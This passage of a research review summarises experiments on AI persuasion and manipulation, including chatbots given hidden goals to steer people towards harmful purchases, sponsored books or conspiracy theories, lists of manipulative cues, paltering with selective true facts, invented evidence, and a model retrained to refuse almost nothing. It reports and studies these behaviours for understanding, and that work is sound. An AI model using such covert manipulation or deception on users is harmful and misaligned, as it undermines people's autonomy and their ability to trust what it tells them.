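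People can feel warmer toward a candidate without changing their vote. Lisa Argyle, a political scientist who did not take part in the study, told Science News that the chatbot changes how warmly people feel about the opposing candidate but not how they view their own.

### Debaters and canvassers against AI

None of these experiments compared AI with skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison in four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. In the first three, listeners discussed one of ten British policy statements by text for about 14 minutes, without knowing whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The AI persuaders were leading commercial models instructed to use facts and evidence.

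The researchers recruited increasingly strong opponents for the AI. They began with ordinary members of the public, then held a four-round tournament with 1,154 people and invited roughly the top tenth. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the ten issues and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. They could win up to £1,000, plus a bonus for each conversation based on how they did against the AI. Finally, the researchers hired 19 canvassers from a fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations each.

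| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching took two four-hour sessions. Debaters could practise against the AI and see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener and what the AI would have said at any point. After coaching, they wrote longer messages and made more claims, but they moved listeners only about one point more, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. The researchers also estimated each human persuader's effect separately, with a method that pulls individual results towards the group average. The best, a coached debater, moved people an estimated 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for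 the AI.

Of the listeners who initially opposed a statement, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of human persuaders. Human persuaders who said they relied on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

The AI was therefore more persuasive at this task than the people the researchers recruited. Those people were not experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians, and the persuaders and listeners were strangers. The rules may also have slowed the humans down. To keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. A campaign worker, by contrast, could paste in prepared answers.

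In the fourth experiment, listeners received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised over £824,000 for the same charity. The AI had instructions to explain what a donation achieves. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence. People can easily give away a pound they have just received for taking part in a study, so this result doesn't show that an AI could persuade them to give away their savings.

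### Slowing the AI down

The debaters wrote 54 words per reply in about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 in less than a second. To find out how much this difference mattered, the researchers made the AI write at the debaters' speed and length.

The speed was easy to control, but models tend to ignore instructions about exact length. The researchers therefore changed the target every day, using the formula:

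today's target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the average length they wanted, M is the AI's average so far, and p is the share of conversations already collected. If the goal was 51 words and the AI had averaged 60 after half the conversations, the next target would be (51 − 30) / 0.5, or 42 words. By the end, the slowed AI averaged 55 words per reply.

The slowed AI did as well as the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points (confidence interval -1.7 to 1.6). This suggests that the AI's arguments were not much better than a champion debater's, word for word, and that its advantage came from producing more of them. A human team could perhaps get some of this advantage by having several people write replies to one listener.

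Slowing the AI reduced its claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Listeners rated the slowed AI about 12 points lower on argument strength and on how much they had learned. Their ratings for enjoyment and for feeling understood fell about half as much, and they found the slowed AI more human.

Across 13 groups of conversations, claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in the groups' average persuasive effects (R² = 0.89), while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. We would expect this difference if listeners could not tell which claims were true. The share of a persuader's claims that were false also had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with whether the listener thought their partner had lied or made things up.

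Claim density does not fully explain persuasion, though. The figures for the coached debaters imply that they made four to five claims per conversation, while the slowed AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. Conversations with the AI were also longer, at 6.4 exchanges compared with 4.7. Each human claim may persuade more, or the debaters may have persuaded people partly in ways that a count of claims misses. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared humans and AI at the same number of claims, including the slowed AI, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive, a difference just short of significance.

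### What remained months later

The researchers contacted the listeners again in September 2026, 5 to 10 months after their conversations, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated their views a second time.

| | Right after the conversation (pp) | Months later (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3) |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 (confidence interval -1.1 to 1.9) |

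About six-sevenths of the AI's effect had disappeared, and the human effect was no longer detectable. In earlier, shorter follow-ups, about a third of the effect on American voters remained after a month, as did 36% to 42% of the effect of the British conversations with GPT-4o. The studies differ too much to fit a single curve to their results, but together they suggest that most of the change disappears within a month and more disappears in the months after.

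The remaining 1.9-point effect suggests that participants were not only giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, because then the effect should have vanished completely. For a campaign, however, a conversation in January would have much less effect on a November vote than one the week before. Someone who talks to an AI every day might be affected much more, but these experiments mostly tested one conversation per issue. The increase in donations did not last either. When the researchers gave people from the fourth experiment another £1 several months later, those who had talked to the AI did not donate detectably more than the rest.

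### Signing a petition

Most of these experiments measured attitudes, but campaigns usually want people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask British adults to sign a real petition on an issue such as facial recognition or child poverty. Signing meant entering a name and email address on a separate website and agreeing to receive emails. The models had instructions not to reveal that they were trying to persuade. In two experiments with 14,779 people in all, the AI conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

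The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that got the most people to sign. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. With only eight strategies, the true correlation could be anywhere from about -0.6 to 0.8, so the experiments cannot rule out a substantial link.

Other results are consistent with the low correlations. Facts about the issue changed attitudes more than most other approaches did, but in the second experiment they got the fewest signatures. In both experiments, the versions of the AI that people felt they had learned most from also changed attitudes most (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85), but they did not get more signatures.

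| Strategy in the second experiment | Extra people who signed (pp) |
|---|---|
| Free choice among all the strategies | 23.7 |
| Planning when and how to sign | 21.2 |
| Getting the person to make increasingly firm commitments | 20.6 |
| Facts about the issue | 16.2 |

The researchers think the difference is between persuading and mobilising. The AI changed attitudes mostly among people who did not already support the petition, but it raised signatures mostly among those who did. A supporter who has not yet signed doesn't need another fact about pig farming, but may just need someone to ask her or help her find the time. This may also be why the AI did well when it explained what a donation to Save the Children achieves. Like the efficacy statement in a fear appeal, that explanation describes what people's own action would accomplish.

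Some of these strategies are closer to manipulation than others. Helping someone plan when to sign is harmless if she wants to sign. Leading her through a series of small commitments relies on her wish to seem consistent, and could get her to sign something she doubts. But the least effective strategy, using only facts about the issue, had more than two-thirds of the effect of the best one, so the other tactics added fairly little. People were also asked only for small favours to a cause, and most of the increase came from those who already agreed with it.

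### What a large number of claims does to a listener

Hackenburg and colleagues say their data cannot show why more claims persuade people more. They suggest several explanations, and the limit on this kind of influence depends on which is right.

Each claim may work as evidence, in which case persuasion would depend on how many good facts there are and how many the listener already knows. This explanation fits the finding that a candidate's opponents moved more. But the AI picked its facts to support whichever statement the researchers assigned, like the manufacturer choosing among his twenty trials, so people who take its claims at face value will move too far. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) quotes Rand as saying that even arguments built on accurate claims can "mislead by omission", which is paltering. Listeners rarely notice false claims,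 so an AI that runs out of true ones can continue with false ones.

Alternatively, longer lists may persuade more because they are more likely to contain the one argument that suits a particular listener. If each claim has a 5% chance of being that argument, 12 claims have a 46% chance of including it, 37 have an 85% chance, and 100 have a 99% chance. Persuasion would then level off at the effect of the best single argument. If so, information about the listener should help the AI find that argument sooner. In the earlier British experiments, such information added less than half a point, which counts against this explanation unless the information was too crude to help.

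Listeners may also take a long list of claims as a sign that the case is strong, which would be an example of the peripheral route in the elaboration likelihood model. If so, further claims would add nothing once the case seemed strong, and the effect should shrink as people learn that a chatbot can produce a long list for almost any conclusion. There is little sign of such a decline so far. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a study in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

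The most worrying explanation is that the AI overloads the listener with claims. In a 14-minute conversation, 37 claims leave less than 23 seconds for each, including the time the listener spends writing replies. She cannot check them, and may not have time to think of objections. This would be manipulation even if every claim were true, because it would work by impairing her reasoning. The limit on how far it could persuade her would depend on how tired or hurried she was rather than on the facts, and she could avoid it by asking for shorter messages.

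Research on attitude change suggests that views fade faster when people form them without much thought. The AI's effect did not fade faster than that of the slower human persuaders, which Hackenburg and colleagues take as some evidence against overload. This evidence is weak because the human persuaders' effect months later was too close to zero to tell what share of it had survived. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, so length alone is probably not the cause.

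Whichever explanation is right, the amount people will read limits how far text can persuade by adding claims. The fitted line uses the logarithm of the number of claims, so each doubling adds about the same amount. Going from the slowed AI's 12 claims to the ordinary AI's 37 added 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points per doubling. If that rate continued, another 10 points would take more than 500 claims. At the AI's usual length, that is about 28,000 words, or two hours of reading, which few people would do even if paid.

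The results from the slowed AI cannot separate these explanations, because the researchers changed the length, the speed and the number of claims together. A better test would keep all 37 claims and give half of the listeners an extra hour to check them. If those listeners changed their views less, the AI's advantage would depend partly on hurrying people.

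## Experiments that tell an AI to manipulate

In the political experiments, researchers mostly told the AI systems to argue well. Other researchers have told an AI to manipulate people and compared it with an AI that had the same aim but no instruction to manipulate. These experiments come closest to measuring rational persuasion and manipulation side by side, although none fully separates the two.

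### The DeepMind study

Akbulut and colleagues published the largest of these experiments in March 2026. They tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Some people rated a public policy, such as letting police use live facial recognition, on a scale from 0 to 100. Some divided an imaginary sum of money between a steady fund and a risky one. The rest chose between two invented health supplements, such as a sleeping tablet that works within 20 minutes but leaves many people groggy and a slower one with few side effects.

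Everyone then learned more about the choice and answered again. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three groups. The manipulation group talked to an AI that had a hidden goal of moving them towards one option and was told to use particular manipulative cues. The no-deception group talked to an AI that had the same kind of hidden goal but was told not to invent misinformation or deceive them. The card group read information cards that favoured one option.

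The researchers looked for eight cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear, by exaggerating dangers or inventing them
- othering and maligning, which means blaming an outside group or giving it bad qualities
- making people doubt their surroundings, such as the news or the people they know
- making people doubt their own judgement or memory
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity, such as the deadline that the doctor invented for his exhausted patient

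Akbulut and colleagues define *propensity* as the rate at which a model uses these cues and *efficacy* as its success in changing beliefs and actions. To measure propensity, they had another language model search the policy conversations for cues. It found at least one in 30.3% of the AI's replies to the manipulation group and 8.8% of its replies to the no-deception group. These rates are approximate. The judging model classified 95% of clear examples correctly but agreed with human raters on only 57% of a set chosen to be difficult.

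The researchers measured efficacy in four ways. A belief counted as strengthened if someone moved at least halfway from their first answer to the end of the scale they already leaned towards, and as switched if they crossed the midpoint. People could also commit in principle, by signing a petition or asking to see an adviser, and then commit money from their bonus. The table shows the share of people who did each, calculated from the researchers' counts.

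| Outcome | Manipulation group | No-deception group | Card group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: strengthened belief | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: switched sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: signed a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Policy: donated money | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: strengthened belief | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance: switched funds | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
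| Finance: invested their bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: strengthened belief | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health: switched supplements | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

On policy, the two AI groups did not differ significantly on any outcome, even though one AI used cues more than three times as often. The AI told to manipulate did significantly better on three of the other eight outcomes: strengthened beliefs in finance, and both kinds of belief change in health. It was ahead on all twelve outcomes, though once by less than a tenth of a point. Such a consistent lead would be unlikely if the instruction made no difference. The outcomes overlap because the same people supply several of them, but the pattern hints at a small real advantage.

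The manipulating AI's advantage in health may have little to do with the cues, because the no-deception AI it was compared with did poorly there. People rated the no-deception AI's knowledge at 2.78 out of 5, compared with 4.32 in the policy task, and it strengthened beliefs less often than the cards did. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that the model's safety training on health made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. The manipulating AI scored 3.32 for knowledge, so it may have persuaded more people because it had more to say. The cue counts can't be used to test this, because the researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations.

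### Which cues went with success

In the policy conversations, people were less likely to move towards the AI's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned an outside group or made them doubt their surroundings. The fear result is surprising, since fear appeals are moderately persuasive on average in the meta-analyses.

These are correlations, and the causation could run the other way. An AI might turn to guilt only after a listener has resisted its first few arguments, which would make guilt look less effective than it is. The researchers also tested many combinations of cue and outcome without adjusting for the number of tests. To find out what a cue does, they would have to choose at random which conversations contained it.

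The finding about doubt still deserves a follow-up, because someone who distrusts the news and the people around her is less likely to check what the AI tells her, much as a suspect kept alone is less likely to check what a detective says.

### Differences between countries

People in India responded differently from people in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the British and Americans differed from each other less often. Indian participants were more willing to commit on policy and health, both in principle and with money, although their beliefs strengthened less. Americans were more likely than the British to strengthen their policy beliefs and to donate.

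The country comparisons show that a belief measure and an action measure can rank the same countries in opposite orders, so a result from British volunteers may not hold elsewhere. They do not show that manipulation works better in one country than another, because they combined all three groups, including the people who only read cards. The differences may instead reflect how readily people in each country sign petitions or use the ends of a scale.

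### Why the comparison is imperfect

The two AIs behaved more alike than their instructions suggest. About 70% of the manipulating AI's replies contained no cue, and some of the no-deception AI's replies contained at least one. If cues were spread randomly across replies, a five-reply conversation would contain at least one cue about 84% of the time in the manipulation group and 37% in the no-deception group.

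Both AIs also hid their goal and argued for one side. People in the no-deception group could not tell how the AI had chosen what to tell them, much like a patient who does not know how many trials the manufacturer ran. The study therefore compares selective argument with selective argument plus extra pressure, and no group received open, rational persuasion.

The stakes were also small. People risked a few dollars at most, on charities, funds and supplements that the researchers had made up, and they could not leave the browser window to check anything. Ethics rules limit such studies, since researchers may not cause real harm to find out whether an AI could. Akbulut and colleagues could be less cautious when another AI played the participant. In those conversations, the judging model found cues in 64.5% of replies when the AI was told to manipulate and 22.3% when it was not. The researchers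 think these rates differ from those in the human conversations probably because of how the simulated participants behaved.

### A hidden goal without a list of tactics

An earlier experiment suggests that an AI with a hidden goal does not need a list of tactics to manipulate people. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues had 233 people talk to one of three versions of GPT-4o about imaginary purchases or emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each problem had one good solution and three harmful ones. A harmful purchase might look cheap but require a subscription that took it over budget.

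A neutral version of the AI was told to help. A manipulative version had a hidden target among the harmful options and was told it would earn points for steering people toward it. A third version had the same target and points, plus a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature.

| Share of decisions that moved to a harmful option | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
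|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

The paper's abstract gives 35.8% instead of 28.3% for neutral advice on purchases, but the gap is large either way. The tactics did not increase the number of harmful decisions, and they may have made the AI's hidden goal easier to notice. In the purchase conversations, 28.9% of people who met the AI with tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13.2% when the AI had just a hidden goal and nobody with the neutral version.

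The result is weak evidence about how manipulation compares with honest argument, because the version without the list was not honest. It knew each person's personality traits and was instructed to consider the vulnerabilities that went with them. Each combination of version and problem type had only about 39 people, too few to detect a modest benefit from the tactics. The choices were hypothetical, and the researchers screened out people with mental or physical health conditions, some of whom might have been easier to manipulate.

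### What concealment costs

A manipulator who wants to stay hidden may have to manipulate less. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American readers to pick an eBook, which they expected to receive. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When people used a search engine that listed sponsored books first, 22.4% chose one, close to the 20% expected by chance. When they used a chatbot told to push the sponsored books, 61.2% chose one.

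Warning people and labelling the sponsored books reduced this to 55.5%, a fall that could be due to chance. Telling the chatbot to conceal what it was doing reduced it to 40.7%. Few people noticed the concealed version, but it was less persuasive because the models wrote less about the sponsored books and gave fewer warnings about the others.

Those warnings, and dull descriptions of the other books, predicted success better than praise for the sponsored ones. The models rarely made things up. They mostly used paltering, which is hard to notice because the reader never sees a fair description to compare it with. The models chose their own tactics in each conversation, so these results are again associations.

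The size of the effect also depends on how much people cared about the books. When the researchers offered $1 in place of the book, at least 61% of people in every group took the money. It is much easier to change which book someone picks when they would rather have a dollar.

### Detecting tactics and warning people about them

If manipulative wording were the main reason an AI persuades people, conversations with more of it should change beliefs more. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tested this with 1,035 people who asked an AI for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. They scored the conversations with four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion. A rating of overall persuasiveness correlated weakly (0.14) with how far beliefs moved, and the other scores had correlations between -0.05 and 0.04. Either the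 tactics made little difference or the methods are poor at spotting the ones that do.

Warnings during a conversation, by contrast, seem to have a large effect. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people who talked to a manipulative agent moved an average of 15.3 points towards its goal on a 100-point scale, compared with 3.3 points for those whose screens flagged its manipulative tactics as they appeared. The tactics may have produced most of the shift, or the flags may have made people distrust everything the agent told them, including its good arguments. Flagging some harmless replies as well would help to distinguish between these explanations.

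### What models do without instructions

The no-deception AI in the DeepMind study used some cues unprompted. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) studied how models usually try to influence people. They simulated 6,000 conversations between five AI models and users who wanted information or advice, then had a language model label the persuasive techniques in the replies.

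Almost every reply from the models contained at least one technique, but the categories were very broad. The most common technique was an appeal to logic, in 68.9% of replies, followed by framing (presenting facts in a particular light), in 34.3%. Only 22.6% of popular human replies to the same questions on Reddit appealed to logic. The humans relied more on negative emotion and personal testimony, and some made threats, which the models never did. In conversations about mental health, the models turned to encouragement, which appeared in 53.1% of their replies.

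When the researchers told the models to be persuasive, appeals to logic rose to 77.4% of replies and framing rose by 18.4 percentage points. Suggestions that the user reflect on the question almost disappeared. A model told only to persuade therefore seems to argue harder and more selectively, instead of turning to guilt or fear. The users in the experiment were simulated, and real users might draw out different behaviour.

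### What a null difference shows about a ceiling

The two DeepMind AIs may have differed in how persuasive they were on policy, even though the study found no significant difference. Among people who began on the other side, 49% switched in the manipulation group and 46% in the no-deception group. With about 520 such people in each group, the true difference could be from about 2 points in favour of the no-deception AI to nearly 10 points in favour of the manipulating one.

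Showing that two methods are equally good takes an equivalence test. Researchers decide in advance what difference would be too small to matter, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a British experiment on telling people that a chatbot intends to persuade them, set such limits in advance and had a calculated 89% chance of confirming equivalence if there was no difference. A similar test of whether the DeepMind groups switched sides at rates within 5 percentage points of each other would need about 2,200 people in each group who began on the other side, four times as many as took part.

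Even a proven tie could have several explanations. Most replies in both groups may have been similar. The cues may have won over some listeners and put off others, which would fit the mixed correlations and the suspicion that Sabour and colleagues recorded. Or a short text chat may be able to move people only so far, whatever the method. Only the last explanation is a limit on persuasion, and it would apply to short chats rather than to manipulation in general.

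The AIs also hadn't been trained to manipulate people. Akbulut and colleagues gave their AI a list of cues and left it to work out how to use them, without the practice that Dezfouli and colleagues' adversaries had. Training an AI on which manipulative replies work on real people would be a stronger test, but an ethics committee would have good reason to refuse it.

Another approach is to work out how much the evidence alone should have persuaded people. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) describes a game in which one player tries to get another to choose a particular option. In one version, human persuaders succeeded with 34% of human listeners. The researchers calculated that a perfectly rational listener with the same information would have made that choice only 2% of the time. Something other than the information therefore produced most of the success.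 It was not necessarily exploitation, because the human listeners did as well as the rational one in 81% of games and better in about 19%. The method also works only when the rational answer is known, which it is not in a conversation about facial recognition.

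## Whether truth persuades better than falsehood in conversation

Someone arguing for a true conclusion can usually find better evidence than someone arguing against it. If listeners respond to evidence, the person arguing for the truth should change more minds than an equally skilled opponent. This difference, if it exists, is a truth advantage.

How large truth's advantage should be depends on what the persuader is free to do. If the supplement manufacturer has to publish his one trial, whatever it shows, the patient will on average end up 24 points more confident when the supplement works than when it doesn't. That advantage almost disappears if he can advertise the best two of twenty trials, and disappears completely if he can make trials up.

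### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories seemed a hard test for evidence, because some psychologists think people hold them to meet emotional needs that facts can't satisfy. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had 2,190 believers talk to the language model GPT-4 Turbo. Participants first wrote down their theory and why they found it convincing. The researchers gave the AI this explanation and a rating of how strongly the participant believed the theory, and told it to argue them out of the belief. A control group discussed something unrelated.

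Belief fell by about 20%, so someone who had been 80% sure would typically end up about 64% sure. The effect was still there two months later. Costello and colleagues report that it also appeared among people with deeply entrenched beliefs, and that it reduced belief in theories not mentioned in the conversation. The psychologist Robbie Sutton noted in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories* that most participants still believed their theory afterwards. He thinks the needs that led them to it remain, and compares a conspiracy theory to junk food, which leaves people hungry.

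Later experiments tested whether the facts were what persuaded people. *Just the facts* varied the conversation in eight ways with 1,297 people, and the effect persisted in most of the variations. The team's later work describes relevant facts and evidence as the key ingredient. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* tested whether the effect depended on who people thought they were talking to, and the same facts also worked when people thought they were talking to a human expert. The political experiments support this, since chatbots that could not use facts persuaded much less. David Rand, who worked on both lines of research, told AFP, in Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), that such results go against the common view that people ignore facts that conflict with their political identity.

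Methods other than presenting facts may also weaken belief. In another experiment, a chatbot asked believers to think about the uncertainties in their theory, and they became less convinced of it. People who did the same exercise without a chatbot also became less convinced.

In all of these conspiracy experiments, the AI argued against the theory. The experiments show that it can use facts to move people towards a conclusion that is probably true, but they don't show whether it would have been less persuasive arguing for a false one.

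### The same AI on both sides

Researchers then ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans, in which an AI argued for a conspiracy theory with some people and against it with others. Each participant described a theory they were unsure about, and another language model checked that they seemed undecided. In the first three experiments, the researchers analysed only people who rated their theory between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Participants could then send the AI up to ten messages before rating the theory again.

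When allowed to lie, the AI raised belief by 13.6 points on average or lowered it by 12.1, depending on which side it argued. The results were similar for the ordinary version of GPT-4o and a version that other researchers had retrained to refuse almost nothing. OpenAI's safeguards did not stop GPT-4o from promoting conspiracy theories when someone told it to.

People also seemed to like the AI more when it was misleading them. Those who heard the case for a conspiracy theory rated the AI as more informative and more collaborative than those who heard the case against, and their trust in AI rose more. Trusting the conversations that felt most helpful would therefore not have protected them. They may have rated the AI higher because most people had already heard the official account of events such as the September 11 attacks, so the arguments against it were newer to them.

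The experiments deliberately included only undecided people, which limits what the result can tell us. Someone who is 50% sure of a theory has little reason to resist an argument from either side. Someone who thinks the moon landings obviously happened might be much harder to persuade than someone who wonders about them. Participants who generally tended to believe in conspiracies were less responsive to the case against their theory, relative to the case for it.

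### True claims and true conclusions

An argument can use true claims to support a false conclusion or false claims to support a true one, and the AI produced some of both. The researchers had a language model with access to a search engine score each factual claim from 0 (completely false) to 100 (completely true). In the first experiment, 19.7% of the claims in favour of the theories scored below 40, but so did 10.0% of the claims against them. Some people who gave up a false belief therefore did so partly because of false claims.

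In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use every persuasive tool it had without lying or inventing evidence.

| Version of GPT-4o | Average accuracy when arguing against the theory | Average accuracy when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained to refuse almost nothing, allowed to lie | 79 | 70 |
| Ordinary, allowed to lie | 89 | 77 |
| Ordinary, told to use only true claims | 91 | 90 |

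The instruction almost closed the gap in accuracy. The model could mostly avoid false claims when told to, which suggests that many of the earlier ones were not honest mistakes. The AI still lowered belief by about 11 points, but now raised it by only about 5.

Part of this difference comes from refusals. In about 15% of the conversations where the AI was supposed to promote a theory, it did not really try, and sometimes it began by supporting the theory but ended up arguing against it as it brought in accurate information. This 15% of conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points on average, so the other 85% must have raised it by about 8 for the overall average to be about 5. When the researchers compared only theories that the AI would argue either way, arguing against a theory changed belief by 3.2 points more than arguing for it, with a confidence interval from 0.2 to 6.1. This advantage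 for truth is small, and the experiment only just detected it.

The remaining effect of about 8 points probably came mostly from paltering. For example, an AI trying to convince someone that the American government staged the September 11 attacks could truthfully say that in 1962 American military leaders proposed staging attacks to justify an invasion of Cuba, but leave out that President Kennedy rejected the plan. The claim would pass a fact-check, and so could the manufacturer's advertisement of his two good trials.

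Even when the AI could lie, most of what it said in support of the theories was accurate. In the quarter of conversations where its claims were most accurate, it raised belief by 13.4 points in the first experiment, 9.7 in the second and 8.2 in the third, so it could mislead people a good deal without much lying. Lying may still add to persuasion, because the AI may have needed fewer lies for theories that had more suggestive facts behind them.

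The researchers treated the case against each conspiracy theory as the true one, but this is less certain than the design implies, because participants chose the theories themselves. Their topics included the origins of COVID-19, on which well-informed people still disagree, and the screening allowed loosely related subjects such as mysterious animals. Some of the theories may have been partly true. If so, the measured advantage of truth is inaccurate, though probably not by much, since most popular conspiracy theories have very little evidence behind them.

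### Why invented facts have no such limit

Evidence limits an honest persuader but not one who invents facts, though their arguments can look exactly the same to a listener.

Suppose a woman is 50% sure that officials covered up the cause of a plane crash, and an AI tells her about a leaked memo in which they discuss doing so. She thinks such a memo would turn up 40% of the time if there had been a cover-up and 2% of the time if not. If she is certain that the AI only cites real documents, the memo has a likelihood ratio of 20, and she should become 95% sure of a cover-up. If the AI invented the memo, her reasoning is still correct, but she was wrong to be certain that the AI only cites real documents.

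Now suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that the AI would invent a memo if it couldn't find one. She would expect to hear about a memo 46% of the time if there had been a cover-up and 11.8% of the time if there hadn't. The likelihood ratio falls to about 3.9, and she should be only 80% sure there was a cover-up. If she thinks the chance of invention is 50%, she should be 58% sure. Even a little suspicion should make the memo much weaker evidence, including when the memo is real.

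Real listeners seem to have too little of this suspicion. In the earlier experiments on political persuasion, people rarely noticed inaccurate claims. If an AI's false claims are as believable as true ones, it can make up as much evidence as it needs, and how far it can change someone's mind depends on how much she trusts it.

A persuader who invents facts can also choose the ones that best suit his case. An honest persuader may have only a dull accident report, while the AI in the example can invent the memo that would be most damaging if it existed. However, a listener can often check by searching for the memo. Paltering is safer when the persuader expects listeners to check, because it uses true statements that a search will confirm.

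### Large changes, corrections and posts

The average effects were about equal when the AI could lie, but the true side did better on some other measures. The AI produced very large changes of belief in 16% of people when it argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one. Perhaps some theories have a simple, decisive rebuttal, whereas even someone skilled at misleading with true statements can only add to the suspicion that a false theory is true. The researchers think truth may have an advantage in producing lasting or important changes of belief, but they did not test this.

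Corrections also worked. In the first three experiments, everyone who had heard the case for a theory afterwards read a notice that the AI might have misled them and answered questions to confirm they understood. They then talked to a second AI that had seen the whole earlier conversation, including the first AI's instructions, and was told to rebut each false claim. Most ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. Learning that a claim was invented should only return listeners to their original level of belief, so the further drop probably came from the second AI's own arguments.

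This correction was close to ideal because it came within minutes, from someone who knew exactly what the first AI had said, and after the researchers had admitted that the first conversation might be misleading. Outside an experiment, a listener may not learn that anyone misled her, and a newspaper that corrects a popular rumour doesn't know which version each reader heard. Correction is even harder after paltering, because there may be no false claim to withdraw.

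The difference was clearest in the mock social media posts people wrote. Conversations against a theory had a large effect on these posts, while conversations in favour had little. An AI could therefore make people more inclined to believe a theory without making them much more inclined to spread it.

Some of this gap may come from the fear of being embarrassed by a public mistake. Someone who begins at 50 and moves up 13.6 points is still only 64% sure, so she might reasonably hesitate to announce that the theory is true. Someone who moves down 12.1 points is about as unsure, but she can post a warning against jumping to conclusions without much risk. The result matters most for theories that spread from person to person. It offers less protection against an AI that can talk to everyone itself, or one that tries to influence votes, which people cast in private.

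### Guardrails

Differences between AI models can also create an apparent truth advantage. The researchers compared four leading models with their usual safeguards and permission to lie, and found no consistent advantage for the true side. One of the four, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories, so people who talked to it would have heard mainly the case against them.

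This helps a good deal if people mostly use models from companies that train them to refuse. But the refusals come from the developer's choices, not from any weakness in the false arguments. Someone who wants to spread a theory can choose another model or retrain one, as the makers of the unrestricted GPT-4o did. Whoever runs the AI can also remove an instruction to tell the truth.

### Theories about events that have just happened

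Old conspiracy theories are easier to debunk than new ones because people have already collected the evidence against them. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested whether an AI could debunk conspiracy theories within days of an event, when few facts were available. They ran one experiment after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and another after the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. They analysed 472 people who held conspiratorial views of the event in the first experiment and 1,042 in the second.

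Half the participants talked for at least five rounds with a version of Google's Gemini that was told to use evidence to argue them out of their theory. A quarter read a fact sheet with 15 items from news reports, and the rest talked to the AI about whether cats or dogs make better companions.

| Fall in belief in the participant's own theory (points out of 100) | Compared with the chat about pets | Compared with the fact sheet |
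|---|---|---|
| Attempt on Trump | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Killing of Kirk | 7.5 | 6.5 |

More people dropped out of the debunking conversations than out of the other groups. Costello and colleagues counted the dropouts as not having changed their minds, which makes the estimates conservative.

The fact sheet lowered belief by only about one point. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* reports Cornell University's summary that the chatbot was five to seven times as effective. That ratio sounds more impressive than the difference in points because the fact sheet did so little. Still, it suggests that listing facts is not enough, and that people may need someone to explain how the facts bear on their own reasons for believing.

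After the assassination attempt on Trump, when almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives, the share of the AI's sentences that relied on facts and reasoning was 9.7 percentage points lower than in conversations about older theories. More of its sentences urged caution until more was known, asked the listener questions, or recommended credible sources. After Kirk's death, when more information was available, its mix of methods was closer to usual. The researchers did not assign these methods at random, so we can't tell which of them worked.

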